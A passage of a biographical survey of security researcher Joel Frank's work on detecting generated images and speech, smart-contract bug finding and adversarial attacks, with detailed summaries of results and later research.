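# Joel Frank: security research on detecting AI-generated images, speech and text

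## Joel Frank's training, research group and career

Joel Frank is a computer security researcher and software engineer who trained at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. Other researchers cite him chiefly for his work on distinguishing real images, voices and texts from ones generated by neural networks. With five Bochum colleagues, he wrote *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), which presents a method for detecting generated images by their frequencies. He is the first author of that paper, of WaveFake, a 2021 data set of generated speech, and of a survey in the United States, Germany and China that tested whether people can recognise generated media. New papers still cite the 2020 paper, including *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) and *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026),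 though citations are only weak evidence that its method still works on current generators.

Frank and his colleagues use "deepfake" to mean any image, recording, video or text that a neural network has made and that can pass for a real one. The everyday sense is narrower, usually a video that puts a famous face on somebody else's body. When Frank started on the subject, the standard way to make convincing fake images was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two neural networks train against each other. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. In Ruhr University Bochum's *This is how artificially generated images reveal their true colours* (2023), Jonas Ricker, a Bochum doctoral student who took up the same problem, likened the pair to a counterfeiter and the police.

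A detector is a classifier that learns from samples labelled real or fake and then labels new ones. It usually generalises poorly, meaning that it does worse on fakes from generators that were absent from its training data. Ricker gave the example of a detector that handles all sorts of GAN images but does much worse on images from diffusion models unless researchers train it further on them. Diffusion models are a newer kind of generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Frank also worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misreads them.

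### From Bochum to Meta

The fullest account of Frank's career is *Joel Frank*, an undated entry in The Org, an online directory of company staff. It is also the only known source for the exact dates. According to the entry, he earned bachelor's and master's degrees in IT security at Bochum and interned at Arvato Supply Chain Solutions in 2015. He worked as a research assistant at Bochum, where he designed tools to detect network intrusions, and at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where he contributed to Perun, a project to help blockchains handle more traffic. He was a doctoral candidate at Bochum from September 2018 to September 2022 and became a software engineer at Meta in November 2022.

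Dated sources fit this outline, though none confirms the months. *Identifying fake voice recordings*, a December 2021 press release from Ruhr University Bochum, places Frank at the university's Chair for Systems Security. The 2023 article on Ricker calls Frank a former colleague. The best evidence for the Meta job is *Challenges and Threats in Generative AI* (Schönherr, 2024), the slides of a talk by his frequent co-author Lea Schönherr, which credit him as "Joel Frank (Meta)". No later dated source has surfaced, so it is only a reasonable guess that he still works there in late 2026. It is also unclear what he does at Meta. The directory gives a job title, but the title doesn't show that he works on deepfake detection.

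It is also uncertain whether he finished the doctorate. Bochum's repository has a full record of his colleague Thorsten Eisenhofer's thesis, *Security of machine learning systems* (2023), including the date of the final examination. No equivalent record has been found for Frank under any title. He may still have earned the degree, but the available evidence only supports calling him a "former doctoral candidate".

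The *Joel Frank* page on dblp, the main open bibliography of computer science, begins with a 2008 paper that is probably by a different Joel Frank. The paper is about transactional memory, a technique for coordinating parts of a program that run at the same time. The next entry is from nine years later, and neither the subject nor the co-author, Robert Chun, appears again.

Frank's public remarks are few and mostly technical. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Recognising fake images using frequency analysis* (2020), he discussed the regular traces that generators leave in images and how reliable they are. There is no known interview or essay in which he addresses the risks of AI more broadly.

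### The Bochum group and its funding

In a German university, a chair is a professor together with the staff and doctoral candidates who work under that professor. Thorsten Holz led the Chair for Systems Security, which was part of the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security, Ruhr University Bochum's centre for security research. A list of the chair's research topics from that period, on the university's website, ranges from finding flaws in compiled programs to web privacy and mobile phone networks. Frank and Eisenhofer appear on it as the two contacts for machine learning security. According to the university's page *Chair for System Security*, Katharina Kohls has led the chair since 2024, and it now focuses on mobile network security and privacy.

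Much of the money came from the German Research Foundation, Germany's main public funder of research, through the CASA programme (Cyber Security in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries). CASA is a "Cluster of Excellence", a large grant that lets many research groups work on one theme for years. Its first phase ran from 2019 to 2025, according to CASA's page *Thorsten Holz*. The adversaries are bodies such as governments and intelligence agencies. Ricker said fake pictures belong in the programme because these actors have the resources to spread propaganda with them. The foundation paid for WaveFake through CASA, and CASA's page on Holz lists most of Frank's other papers among its publications.

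Holz works on systems security, the protection of software and machines in actual use. Apart from the 2008 paper, he co-authored everything on Frank's dblp list except WaveFake. He moved to the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in October 2021, according to CISPA's *ERC Consolidator Grant for Project "Resilient and Sustainable Software Security"*. Frank, whose group he headed, left Bochum about a year after he did. Holz is now a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dr. Thorsten Holz*.

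Schönherr, the audio specialist, came from signal processing. She wrote WaveFake with Frank and also worked on the image paper, the survey and Dompteur, a 2021 defence for speech recognition systems. By 2024 she was leading a team at CISPA. Eisenhofer led the work on Dompteur and contributed to the image paper and the survey. He also joined CISPA's faculty, and in an interview with Theobald (2026), *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself*, he complained that researchers often study attacks on a model in isolation, when attackers target the larger system around it. His complaint fits his training in a systems security group, which Frank shared.

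Two professors from neighbouring chairs contributed mathematical expertise. Asja Fischer, who works on machine learning, co-wrote the image paper, the survey and a paper on attacking Bayesian neural networks. Fischer was still at Bochum in 2024, according to Schönherr's slides, and a group page at Ruhr University Bochum lists a 2026 paper by her, Ricker and others on detecting another class of generated images. Dorothea Kolossa, who was at the Chair of Digital Signal Processing in 2020, worked on the image paper and on Dompteur.

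### Security work outside synthetic media

Frank's first known paper, SDN-Guard (2017), is about network security rather than AI. In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller decides how traffic flows, based on instructions from applications. An attacker can take over the whole network by planting a rootkit, malware that hides its own presence, in the controller. SDN-Guard looks for rootkits by comparing two views of how the network is programmed. An instruction that a rootkit hides in one view can show up as a mismatch with the other. The evaluation found the system effective and adaptable to different applications. Frank was the third of five authors.

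He had a smaller part in *AURORA* (Blazytko, Schlögel and colleagues, 2020), as fifth of seven authors. *AURORA* analyses crashes statistically to find and explain their root cause. Automated testing tools now crash programs far faster than engineers can work out why each crash happened. Earlier aids either handled only certain kinds of fault or pointed to a machine instruction without explaining what had gone wrong there.

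In this period, Frank led a project on finding bugs in smart contracts, which are programs that live on a blockchain and move funds according to fixed rules. A single bug can be worth millions to whoever finds it first. *ETHBMC* (Frank, Aschermann and Holz, 2020) reviewed eight existing tools for finding such bugs on Ethereum, the blockchain that introduced smart contracts in practice. Each tool fell short on at least one of three operations common in real contracts: calling other contracts, copying blocks of memory, and computing cryptographic hashes.

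Their own tool uses symbolic execution. It treats a contract's input as an unknown instead of a particular value, and follows both sides of every branch in the code. Along each path, it collects the conditions the input would have to meet. It then adds a condition describing a harmful outcome, such as a stranger emptying the account, and passes all the conditions to a solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy them all, those values are a working attack. The last three letters of the tool's name stand for "bounded model checker", because the search covers only a limited depth.

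A theft from the Parity wallet shows why all three gaps mattered. The wallet kept most of its code in a shared library contract, and anyone could call the function that sets the wallet's owners because the developers had forgotten to mark it as private. The thief called that function to become the owner, and in a second transaction took more than 150,000 Ether, worth about $30 million at the time. To find this flaw automatically, a tool has to follow calls between two contracts, handle copied memory and hashes, and link two transactions, the first of which looks harmless by itself. Frank and colleagues report that ETHBMC was the first method to find the flaw without human help, and that it also produced a second attack that the thief had not used.

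They then used ETHBMC to scan the roughly 2.2 million accounts active on Ethereum as of December 2018. It produced 5,905 inputs that trigger a vulnerability, 22.8% more than teEther, the best earlier tool for generating such attacks, and took less time. Of these inputs, 1,989 would let an attacker destroy a contract, and the rest would let an attacker take money out. The scan is better evidence than the paper's head-to-head tests, which used small examples the researchers had written to contain the three difficulties. Anybody can also check the inputs, whereas many tools give only warnings.

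Frank turned to attacks on machine learning itself in a paper on Bayesian neural networks, to which he and Sina Däubener contributed equally. The Org describes his doctoral research as work on such attacks, although most of his papers from those years are about something else.

An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for each weight, and it makes a prediction by drawing many sets of weights and averaging the results. Some researchers had hoped that this randomness would protect against adversarial examples. The simplest way to make such an example is the fast gradient sign method:

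$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the weights and *L* the network's error. The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the error, and ε sets the size of the change. In a Bayesian network, every draw of weights gives a different gradient, so an attacker has to average over several draws, each of which takes time.

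Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) proposed a shortcut for attacking Bayesian neural networks, called MEAN, in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*. MEAN replaces each weight's distribution with its average, which leaves an ordinary network, then attacks that network and uses the resulting image against the Bayesian one. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, MEAN was about as strong as the usual method with five draws of the weights, and took 88 milliseconds per batch of images compared with 366 for the usual method. On Fashion MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothing, it was about as strong as the usual method with seven draws.

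Although MEAN is an attack, its speed helps defenders most, because a developer who wants a robust network has to make adversarial examples throughout training and repeat this for every design under consideration, while a criminal needs only one example that works and can wait for it. Training with MEAN took 336 seconds on Fashion MNIST, compared with 3,549 for the slowest alternative. That alternative, which builds each example in many small steps with ten draws of the weights, produced more robust networks, and a version with five draws also beat MEAN consistently. Däubener and colleagues therefore recommend MEAN for the early stages of development and the strongest available attack for training the final model. They tested MEAN only on small networks and on images of 28 by 28 pixels, so it is unclear how well it would work on larger ones.

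## Detecting generated images by their frequencies, 2020 to 2021

Frank's best-known method relies on detail that people barely notice. Slow changes in brightness, as across a cheek or a clear sky, are called low frequencies, and fast changes, as across hair, are called high frequencies. A frequency spectrum shows how much of each an image contains. In a 2023 article by Ruhr University Bochum, Ricker pointed out that a picture with altered high frequencies looks almost the same as the original. A generator can therefore get high frequencies wrong and still produce a convincing face.

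To compute the spectrum, *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is also part of JPEG compression. For an image *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, the formula can be written as:

$$D(j,k) = c_j\,c_k \sum_{x=0}^{W-1}\;\sum_{y=0}^{H-1} I(x,y)\,\cos\frac{\pi j\,(2x+1)}{2W}\,\cos\frac{\pi k\,(2y+1)}{2H}$$

*I* is the brightness of the pixel at position (*x*, *y*), and the two *c* terms only scale the result. Each pair *j* and *k* stands for one pattern of light and dark waves, with *j* half-waves across the image and *k* half-waves down it. To measure how much of a pattern the image contains, the DCT multiplies every pixel by the pattern's value at that point and adds up the products, which mostly cancel out if the pattern is weak. These sums form a table as large as the image, with low frequencies in the top left corner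 and high ones in the bottom right.

In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so low frequencies account for most of the picture. On average, power falls with frequency *f* roughly as 1/*f*², so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. Frank's team saw this smooth decline when they averaged the spectra of 10,000 photographs of faces. The average spectrum of 10,000 faces generated by StyleGAN, a leading GAN of the time, had too much energy at high frequencies and a regular grid running across it.

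Such a regular trace of the generating process is called an artefact. To test whether only StyleGAN produced the grid, the team analysed 10,000 pictures of dogs from each of four GANs (BigGAN, ProGAN, StyleGAN and SN-DCGAN), taken from a public image-generation competition. The grid was common among them, although StyleGAN's pictures were the closest to real photographs.

Xu Zhang and colleagues had already shown the grid in 2019, using a related transform, and Frank's team extended the finding to the DCT, according to *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022). The 2020 paper also added a comparison across GANs, a test of the cause and a detector that needs little computation.

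### Why upsampling leaves a grid

A GAN's generator starts from a short list of numbers and enlarges it in steps. The StyleGAN that made the faces turned 100 numbers into an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each enlargement, or upsampling, typically doubles the width and height, and the generator has to fill in the missing values.

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows how enlarging an image can add an unwanted frequency. A row of pixels whose brightness, measured from the average, repeats the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 forms a wave with a period of four pixels. Doubling the row's length should give a smooth wave with a period of eight. The simplest method copies each pixel into the gap beside it, which gives 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0. This staircase is exactly the sum of the wanted wave and an unwanted copy with three times the frequency and about 41% of the strength.

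Blurring the row afterwards weakens the copy. The filter [1,2,1] replaces each pixel with a weighted average in which the pixel counts twice and its two neighbours once each. The wider filter [1,4,6,4,1] averages each pixel with four neighbours, using those weights. Copying pixels multiplies a wave of period *p* by cos(π/*p*), the first filter multiplies it by the square of that number, and the second by its fourth power. The unwanted wave therefore shrinks from 0.414 of the wanted one to 0.414³, or about 7%, with the first filter, and to 0.414⁵, or about 1%, with the second. A real generator doubles the image several times, in both directions. Each doubling also copies the unwanted waves that remain from the previous one, so the copies appear at regular intervals across the spectrum.

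Frank's team tested this explanation by training three versions of StyleGAN, one for each way of filling the gaps, on pictures of bedrooms. They then trained a linear classifier, which can only weight each input value and add up the results, to separate the fakes from real photographs.

| Method | Unwanted wave in the example | Accuracy on DCT values | Accuracy on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying neighbours | 41% | 98.24% | 74.77% |
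| Copying, then [1,2,1] | 7% | 85.96% | 62.13% |
| Copying, then [1,4,6,4,1] | 1% | 84.20% | 52.64% |

Smoother upsampling made the fakes harder to detect, as the explanation predicts, but the last step, to a wider filter, lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than two points. The small drop surprised the team, who trained another classifier with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The remaining weights still formed a grid. The wave example suggests why. If the original wave has a period of four pixels, its unwanted copy is fairly easy to filter out, but if the period is close to two pixels, the copy stays nearly as strong as the original with any of the filters. Some trace therefore remains, and a small neural network separated all three sets perfectly.

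### How well the detector worked

The main test used the StyleGAN faces. The team trained a linear classifier on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images and tested it on 5,000 of each. It scored 75.78% on raw pixels and 100% on DCT values, which represent an image's frequencies. The perfect score was for a generator that the classifier had seen in training.

In a harder test, a classifier had to identify an image's source as either a camera or one of four GANs. Frank's team built a network with about 170,000 weights, roughly 2% of the 9 million or so in an earlier network for this task by Ning Yu and colleagues. Using DCT values, the smaller network was 99.64% accurate on bedrooms and 99.07% accurate on celebrity faces. Yu's network, which used pixels, reached 98.33% and 99.70%. The smaller network's slightly lower accuracy on faces makes the result more mixed than the paper's summary suggests.

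Training on DCT values instead of pixels also reduced the amount of data needed. When the small network was trained on a fifth of the bedroom images, its accuracy fell from 98.95% to 85.82% with pixels, but from 99.64% to 99.14% with DCT values. The difference was much smaller for faces, where accuracy fell by 1.47 points with pixels and 0.60 points with DCT values.

Images on social media have usually been processed, so the team also blurred, cropped, compressed or added noise to the bedroom pictures. A DCT network trained on clean images scored 83.52% with cropping, 71.86% with compression, 61.42% with blur and 48.99% with noise. These figures overstate its accuracy on altered images, because the team altered only about half of the images in each test. If the network did as well as before on the untouched half, it named the right source for less than a quarter of the blurred pictures and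 almost none of the noisy ones. Guessing among the five sources would be right about 20% of the time.

Training on altered images restored most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy rose to 93.61% with blur, 94.83% with compression and 89.56% with noise, each higher than for the pixel network trained the same way. The method can cope with ordinary processing if the user knows roughly what kind to expect. However, the paper acknowledges that Carlini and Farid (2020) fooled its classifier with adversarial examples.

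### Two predictions about the future

The paper predicts that the method will remain usable because it relies on a basic property of "today's GANs", which turn a small list of numbers into a large image. Frank went further in the 2020 press release from Ruhr University Bochum. He called the artefacts "a structural problem of all deep learning algorithms" and said the team assumed that these artefacts "will always tell us" whether an image is fake. The team had tested only GANs in the paper, so the experiments could not support a claim about every kind of generator.

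The team had reasons to think the flaw would be hard to fix. Removing upsampling would mean working at full resolution throughout the network, which they considered infeasible. They also tried to train a GAN to produce correct spectra, either by adding a second discriminator that used DCT values or by penalising the generator for a wrong spectrum. Neither method had any effect when given little weight, and both made training collapse when given more.

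Others soon found an easier way to remove the spectral artefacts. According to *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), Chandrasegaran and colleagues showed that a small change to a GAN's upsampling layer makes them disappear, and Dong and colleagues got the same result on eight architectures. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes the effect more narrowly, as removing most of the mismatch in how fast energy declines at high frequencies. Even on the narrower reading, someone who controls the generator can remove part of the evidence with little effort.

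### The 2021 replication

Frank also tested his own detector on generators it had not seen, as part of a replication of *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the usual type of network for images. Wang's team had trained a standard image classifier, ResNet50, on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half generated by ProGAN. They then tested it on 11 generators, including face-swapping software and programs that brighten or sharpen photographs, and it did well on most of them.

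They measured performance by average precision. To calculate it, one sorts the test images by the detector's score, from most to least likely to be fake, then goes down the list and records, at each fake, the percentage of images so far that are fake. The average of these percentages is 100 for a perfect ranking and about 50 for a random one. Mean average precision is the average over all 11 generators. The measure needs no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare but overstates how well they work in practice, where users have to pick a threshold without knowing which generator made the image.

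Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch and confirmed its main findings. Varied training data helped the detector generalise, and augmentation (blurring and compressing some of the training images) usually did too. Frank and Holz misread the label "Blur + JPEG" and applied either both steps or neither to each image, whereas Wang's team had decided separately whether to blur it and whether to compress it, with a 50% chance each time.

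The mistaken version scored 93.8, against 90.8 in the original and 91.4 after the two researchers corrected it. This may not be a real improvement, because much of the gain came from the face-swapping images, one of three test sets on which scores varied noticeably between identical runs. Each run took 42 hours on a graphics processor, so they did not repeat the runs often enough to find out.

In a more revealing experiment, which Wang's team had not done, Frank and Holz trained a ResNet50 on DCT values and compared it with the usual pixel version. Frank's DCT method did clearly worse, averaging 74.5 to 82.4 depending on the augmentation, against 86.0 to 91.2 for the pixel detector. The comparison slightly favored the pixel network, which had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, while the DCT network was trained from scratch. That difference alone may not explain the pattern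 of failures.

Without augmentation, the DCT detector beat the pixel detector on BigGAN (87.5 against 77.0) and GauGAN (96.0 against 73.5). It scored only 63.1 on CycleGAN, another GAN. On the face-swapping, sharpening and brightening programs it scored 57.0, 52.2 and 43.7, which is about as good as guessing. Wang and colleagues note that all 11 generators use upsampling, but these uneven scores suggest that upsampling doesn't leave the same recognisable trace in all their images. The detector seems to have learned ProGAN's trace, which helps it detect images from some related generators but not others.

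Frank and Holz also compared detectors trained on images from StyleGAN2, which was new in 2020, with detectors trained on images from the older ProGAN. Without augmentation, the StyleGAN2 detectors averaged 76.2 and the ProGAN detectors 86.4. Frank and Holz suspected that ProGAN has more in common with the generators in the test, most of which were older. The size of the gap is uncertain because they used only two categories of picture, cats and horses, but they concluded that people who rely on detectors might have to keep updating the detectors' training data.

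### Diffusion models

By 2022, diffusion models were replacing GANs as the leading image generators. The new models were a good test of the idea that upsampling always leaves a grid, because their noise-removing networks usually upsample too. Ricker and colleagues, including Holz and Fischer, compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on the same set of bedroom pictures.

Ricker's team first tested three existing detectors, including Wang's but not Frank's. All three did much worse on diffusion images than on GAN images. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real photographs, the best one caught 99.7% of GAN images but only 25.7% of diffusion images. Retraining solved the problem for generators included in the training data. A detector trained on all five diffusion models also caught 94.26% of GAN images, while one trained on all five GANs caught only 26.34% of diffusion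 images. The team suggests that GANs leave conspicuous traces of their own, and that a detector trained on GAN images learns those instead of the subtler traces that both families share.

The spectra support this. All five GANs produced a clear grid, and four of the five diffusion models produced almost none. The exception was the latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a small compressed version of the image, then uses a second network, the decoder, to enlarge it to full size. Its grid was fainter than a GAN's but plainly visible. This exception matters in practice because Stable Diffusion, a popular free generator, has the same design.

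GAN images usually have too much energy at high frequencies, whereas images from all five diffusion models had too little towards the top of the spectrum. Ricker's team traced this to the last few steps of noise removal, which produce the finest detail and are the hardest to get right. The usual training method gives those steps less weight than an exact statistical match would require, because this makes the pictures look better to people. A simple classifier detected diffusion images more accurately from their spectra than from their pixels, as Frank's had with GAN images. With either input, though, it was much less accurate than on GAN images.

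Frank's broad prediction failed within about two years, because upsampling inside the generator was not enough to produce a grid. His narrower idea, that a spectrum can contain evidence that people can't see in the image, held up better.

### Current image generators

In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) still found the grid, as strong peaks in the spectra of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3. Such peaks typically repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels, the spacing expected from repeated doubling. The team built a simple detector that needs no training and only measures the energy at those points. With a threshold set to flag 5% of real photographs, the version for an 8-pixel spacing caught every image from Midjourney and Flux 1.1 Pro and 98.5% of those from DALL·E 3, but only 53.6% from Stable Diffusion XL and 30.4% from Starry AI.

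These are good results for such a crude tool, but all the images were uncompressed. JPEG compression leaves its own grid, and Mandelli and colleagues expect that it would easily fool their detector. They also erased the peaks from the fakes and ran five modern neural detectors on them again. Only one depended heavily on the peaks, losing more than 45% of its correct detections on average, while the other four relied mostly on something else.

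Later work confirms that the trace in latent diffusion images comes mostly from compression and decoding. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), researchers passed real photographs through these stages of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without generating anything. This alone reproduced 97.3% of the change they were measuring, and adding the noise-removing network contributed only 1.6%. A detector that looks for this trace may therefore flag a real photograph that somebody has run through the same stages.

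The trace can also depend on how somebody uses a service. *Mi-Ripple* (2026), a study of images that deteriorate under repeated AI editing, looked for grids in images from two access routes to commercial generators. It reports a grid in all 43 images from one route. The other route gave no grid in 20 images at 1,280 by 720 pixels, but a grid in all six at 1,536 by 1,024. Knowing which company is behind a generator is therefore not enough to predict whether its images have a grid. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes a similar point about early detectors in general, whose cues often reflected one way of building a generator more than the fact that an image was synthetic.

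Researchers have since looked for more persistent frequency traces. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* reports a small rise in energy at the very end of the spectrum in images from many kinds of generator, and attributes it to other operations inside the network. However, resizing and compression, which social networks apply routinely, tend to remove any high-frequency trace.

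Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, studied detectors that avoid much of this problem. These detectors build on large, general-purpose vision models trained on huge image collections. One used DINOv3, and the only fakes in its training data came from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its average score across ten generators was still 98.8, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, and it remained fairly stable under resizing and quite heavy compression. It even worked on PixelDiT, a 2025 model that has no separate decoder.

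Cozzolino and colleagues swapped frequency bands between real and regenerated versions of the same picture and found that such detectors rely mainly on low and middle frequencies. Generated images still differ from photographs in their spectra, but the high-frequency grid that made Frank's paper known is not among the most durable differences. One of the newest detectors to measure the spectrum directly, in *AIGI-26* (2026), is only one branch of a larger system. It first shrinks larger images to 128 pixels on the longer side, which removes most of the fine detail.

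Images from current commercial generators are still not easy to detect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, found that existing detectors perform worse on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports accuracy for individual generators. The detectors its researchers trained had not seen images from any of these generators. The released version of SPAI, a detector based on spectra, was right 62.9% of the time on GPT-Image-2 and 60.3% on Nano Banana Pro. Retraining it on newer data raised these figures to 71.9% and 88.9%. No detector in the comparison, spectral or not, scored above 76.4% on GPT-Image-2, which is too low to determine whether a single picture is real.

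## Generated speech and attacks on speech recognition, 2021

Two of Frank's 2021 projects deal with sounds that microphones pick up and computers can use, but people can't hear. Dompteur protects speech recognisers, the programs that turn speech into text, by removing inaudible sound. WaveFake is a data set of generated speech. Frank and Schönherr used it to look for traces that listeners miss, much as Frank's earlier detector had done with images.

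### Dompteur: making attacks audible

An attacker can give a voice assistant orders by altering a recording so that the assistant's speech recogniser transcribes it as a command, while a person still hears the original words. The most advanced attacks put the changes in sounds that people can't hear. Schönherr published one such attack in 2019.

In *Dompteur* (2021), Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, including Frank as third author, observed that attackers had broken every earlier defence. They therefore accepted that some attacks would succeed and tried to make those attacks noticeable to a person.

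Their method uses three limits of hearing. Each frequency has a minimum loudness below which people can't hear it. A loud tone raises this threshold for nearby frequencies. After a loud sound, the ear also needs a few hundred milliseconds before it can pick up a quieter one of the same frequency. Dompteur estimates the resulting thresholds with a hearing model from the MPEG-1 audio standard, then applies a mask *M* to the recording:

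$$M(n,k)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(n,k)\le H(n,k)+\Phi\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*S* is the strength of frequency *k* in the short time slice *n*, and *H* is the hearing threshold for that frequency and time slice. Multiplying the recording by *M* deletes everything at or below the threshold plus a margin of Φ decibels. A second filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which hardly occur in speech. The team then retrained Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, on the filtered recordings.

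Ordinary Kaldi got 5.90% of words wrong on normal recordings and 8.74% on filtered ones, so it relied partly on sounds that people can't hear. Dompteur, with Φ at zero, got 6.33% wrong on normal recordings and 6.10% on filtered ones.

To test the defence, the team gave an attacker full knowledge of the system and 50 recordings of about five seconds each. The attacker had to make the recogniser transcribe each one as "send secret financial report". The original hidden attack never worked against Dompteur, but a version adapted to the filters succeeded on all 50 recordings when the margin, Φ, was zero. It succeeded on 46 with a margin of 6 decibels, on two with 12, and on none with 14. Most of the protection therefore came from the margin, which also deletes quiet sounds that people can hear. The 14-decibel margin raised the word error rate to 7.83%.

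The paper's main result is that attacks on Dompteur needed 24.33 decibels more noise on average than hidden attacks on ordinary Kaldi. This figure is for the 12-decibel margin, where only two attacks succeeded. The figure for the 6-decibel margin, an increase of about 13 decibels, is more reliable because it is based on 46 successful attacks. In those attacks, the noise had roughly three times the energy of the speech.

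In a listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of attacks on both systems, and gave clearly lower ratings to the attacks on Dompteur. They could compare each recording with a clean original, so the test shows that the noise is audible, but not that somebody at home would notice it and suspect an attack. The team fed the recordings straight into the recogniser and did not test attacks played through a loudspeaker, which they expected to need even more noise.

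### How computers generate and represent speech

*WaveFake* (Frank and Schönherr, 2021) deals with generated voices that fool people. In 2019, criminals used such a voice to impersonate a chief executive and took $243,000 from a British company. Frank and Schönherr argued that deepfake research had concentrated on images and neglected sound.

Speech generators of the time typically worked in two stages. One model turned text into a compact description of the sound, and a second, called a vocoder, turned that description into a waveform. WaveFake focuses on vocoders.

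The compact description is often a spectrogram, which shows how the frequencies in a recording change over time. To make one, a program cuts the recording into overlapping slices of, say, 20 milliseconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice. Many generators use a version based on the Mel scale, which reflects the fact that people distinguish low frequencies more finely than high ones:

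$$f_{\text{mel}} = 2595\,\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

Here *f* is the frequency in hertz. On this scale, the range from 0 to 1,000 Hz covers 1,000 units, while the range from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz covers only about 138. A Mel spectrogram sums the energy in bands evenly spaced on the Mel scale, so the bands are wider at higher frequencies and blur the detail there.

Detectors often use a shorter summary of the same information, called cepstral coefficients. To compute them, they take the logarithm of the energy in each band and apply the discrete cosine transform, which Frank had used on images. With Mel bands, about 35% of the scale up to 8,000 Hz covers the lowest eighth of the frequencies and only 5% covers the highest. Linear-frequency coefficients use bands of equal width in hertz, so each eighth gets the same share and more high-frequency detail survives.

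### The WaveFake recordings

Most of WaveFake consists of copies of real recordings. Frank and Schönherr started with LJSPEECH, a public set of 13,100 English clips in which one woman reads from non-fiction books, and 5,000 sentences from JSUT, in which one woman speaks Japanese. They converted the clips into Mel spectrograms and used vocoders to turn these back into sound. Each copy therefore has a real counterpart with the same words, which makes the two easy to compare. The copies also keep the real speaker's timing, so a detector trained on them learns mainly about vocoders and little about mistakes in the first stage.

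The vocoders were MelGAN (in two sizes), its later variants Multi-band MelGAN and Full-band MelGAN, Parallel WaveGAN, HiFi-GAN and WaveGlow. All except WaveGlow are GANs. A complete text-to-speech system produced one more set from about 16,000 new phrases.

Sources give different sizes for WaveFake because the data set grew. Frank and Schönherr counted nine sets of clips from five types of generator in their conference abstract, and ten sets from six types in the expanded paper, with 117,985 clips and about 196 hours of sound. The download page for version 1.1.0 of *WaveFake* (2021) lists 104,885 clips. The difference is 13,100 clips, the size of one LJSPEECH set. The missing set was probably HiFi-GAN, which the page's reference list omits. The page for version 1.2.0 repeats the old count, although the file had grown from 23.4 to 28.9 gigabytes. Later users such as Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022),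 in *SpecRNet*, also give the old number.

In a press release from Ruhr University Bochum, Schönherr said that no such data set for audio deepfakes had existed before. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the ASVspoof competition had published 122,299 clips in 2019, with 107 speakers and 19 generating methods. That competition was about fooling systems that verify a speaker's identity rather than fooling people.

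Frank and Schönherr found that every vocoder made the English speaker's voice slightly lower and less varied in pitch. The clearest differences were at high frequencies, and listeners generally couldn't hear them. MelGAN and WaveGlow also left a repeating horizontal pattern in the spectrogram. The other vocoders had been trained with a penalty for errors in the spectrum and didn't leave this pattern. A similar penalty had failed when Frank's team tried it on an image GAN.

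### Average accuracy and robustness

Frank and Schönherr tested two detectors from the ASVspoof competition. The first uses two Gaussian mixture models, one trained on real speech and the other on fakes. Each model describes its training recordings as a blend of bell curves, 128 in the basic version, and the detector checks which model makes a new recording more probable. The second, RawNet2, is a neural network that works directly on the waveform.

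They measured performance by the equal error rate (EER). A detector scores each recording, and a threshold separates "real" from "fake". The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted as real equals the share of real recordings rejected as fake. An EER of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A rate near 1 means the detector separates the two groups well but swaps their labels.

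For each kind of detector, they trained seven versions, each on a single vocoder, and seven more, each on all vocoders but one. They tested every version on all ten sets. The mixture models in the table use linear-frequency coefficients. With Mel coefficients, the average for a single training set was never better than 0.214, which suggests that the high-frequency detail matters.

| Test | Mixture models | RawNet2 |
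|---|---|---|
| Trained on one vocoder, average EER | 0.062 to 0.222 | 0.258 to 0.363 |
| Trained on all but one, average EER | 0.058 to 0.086 | 0.040 to 0.241 |
| Simulated phone call, EER on each set | 0.000 to 0.006 | 0.008 to 0.937 |

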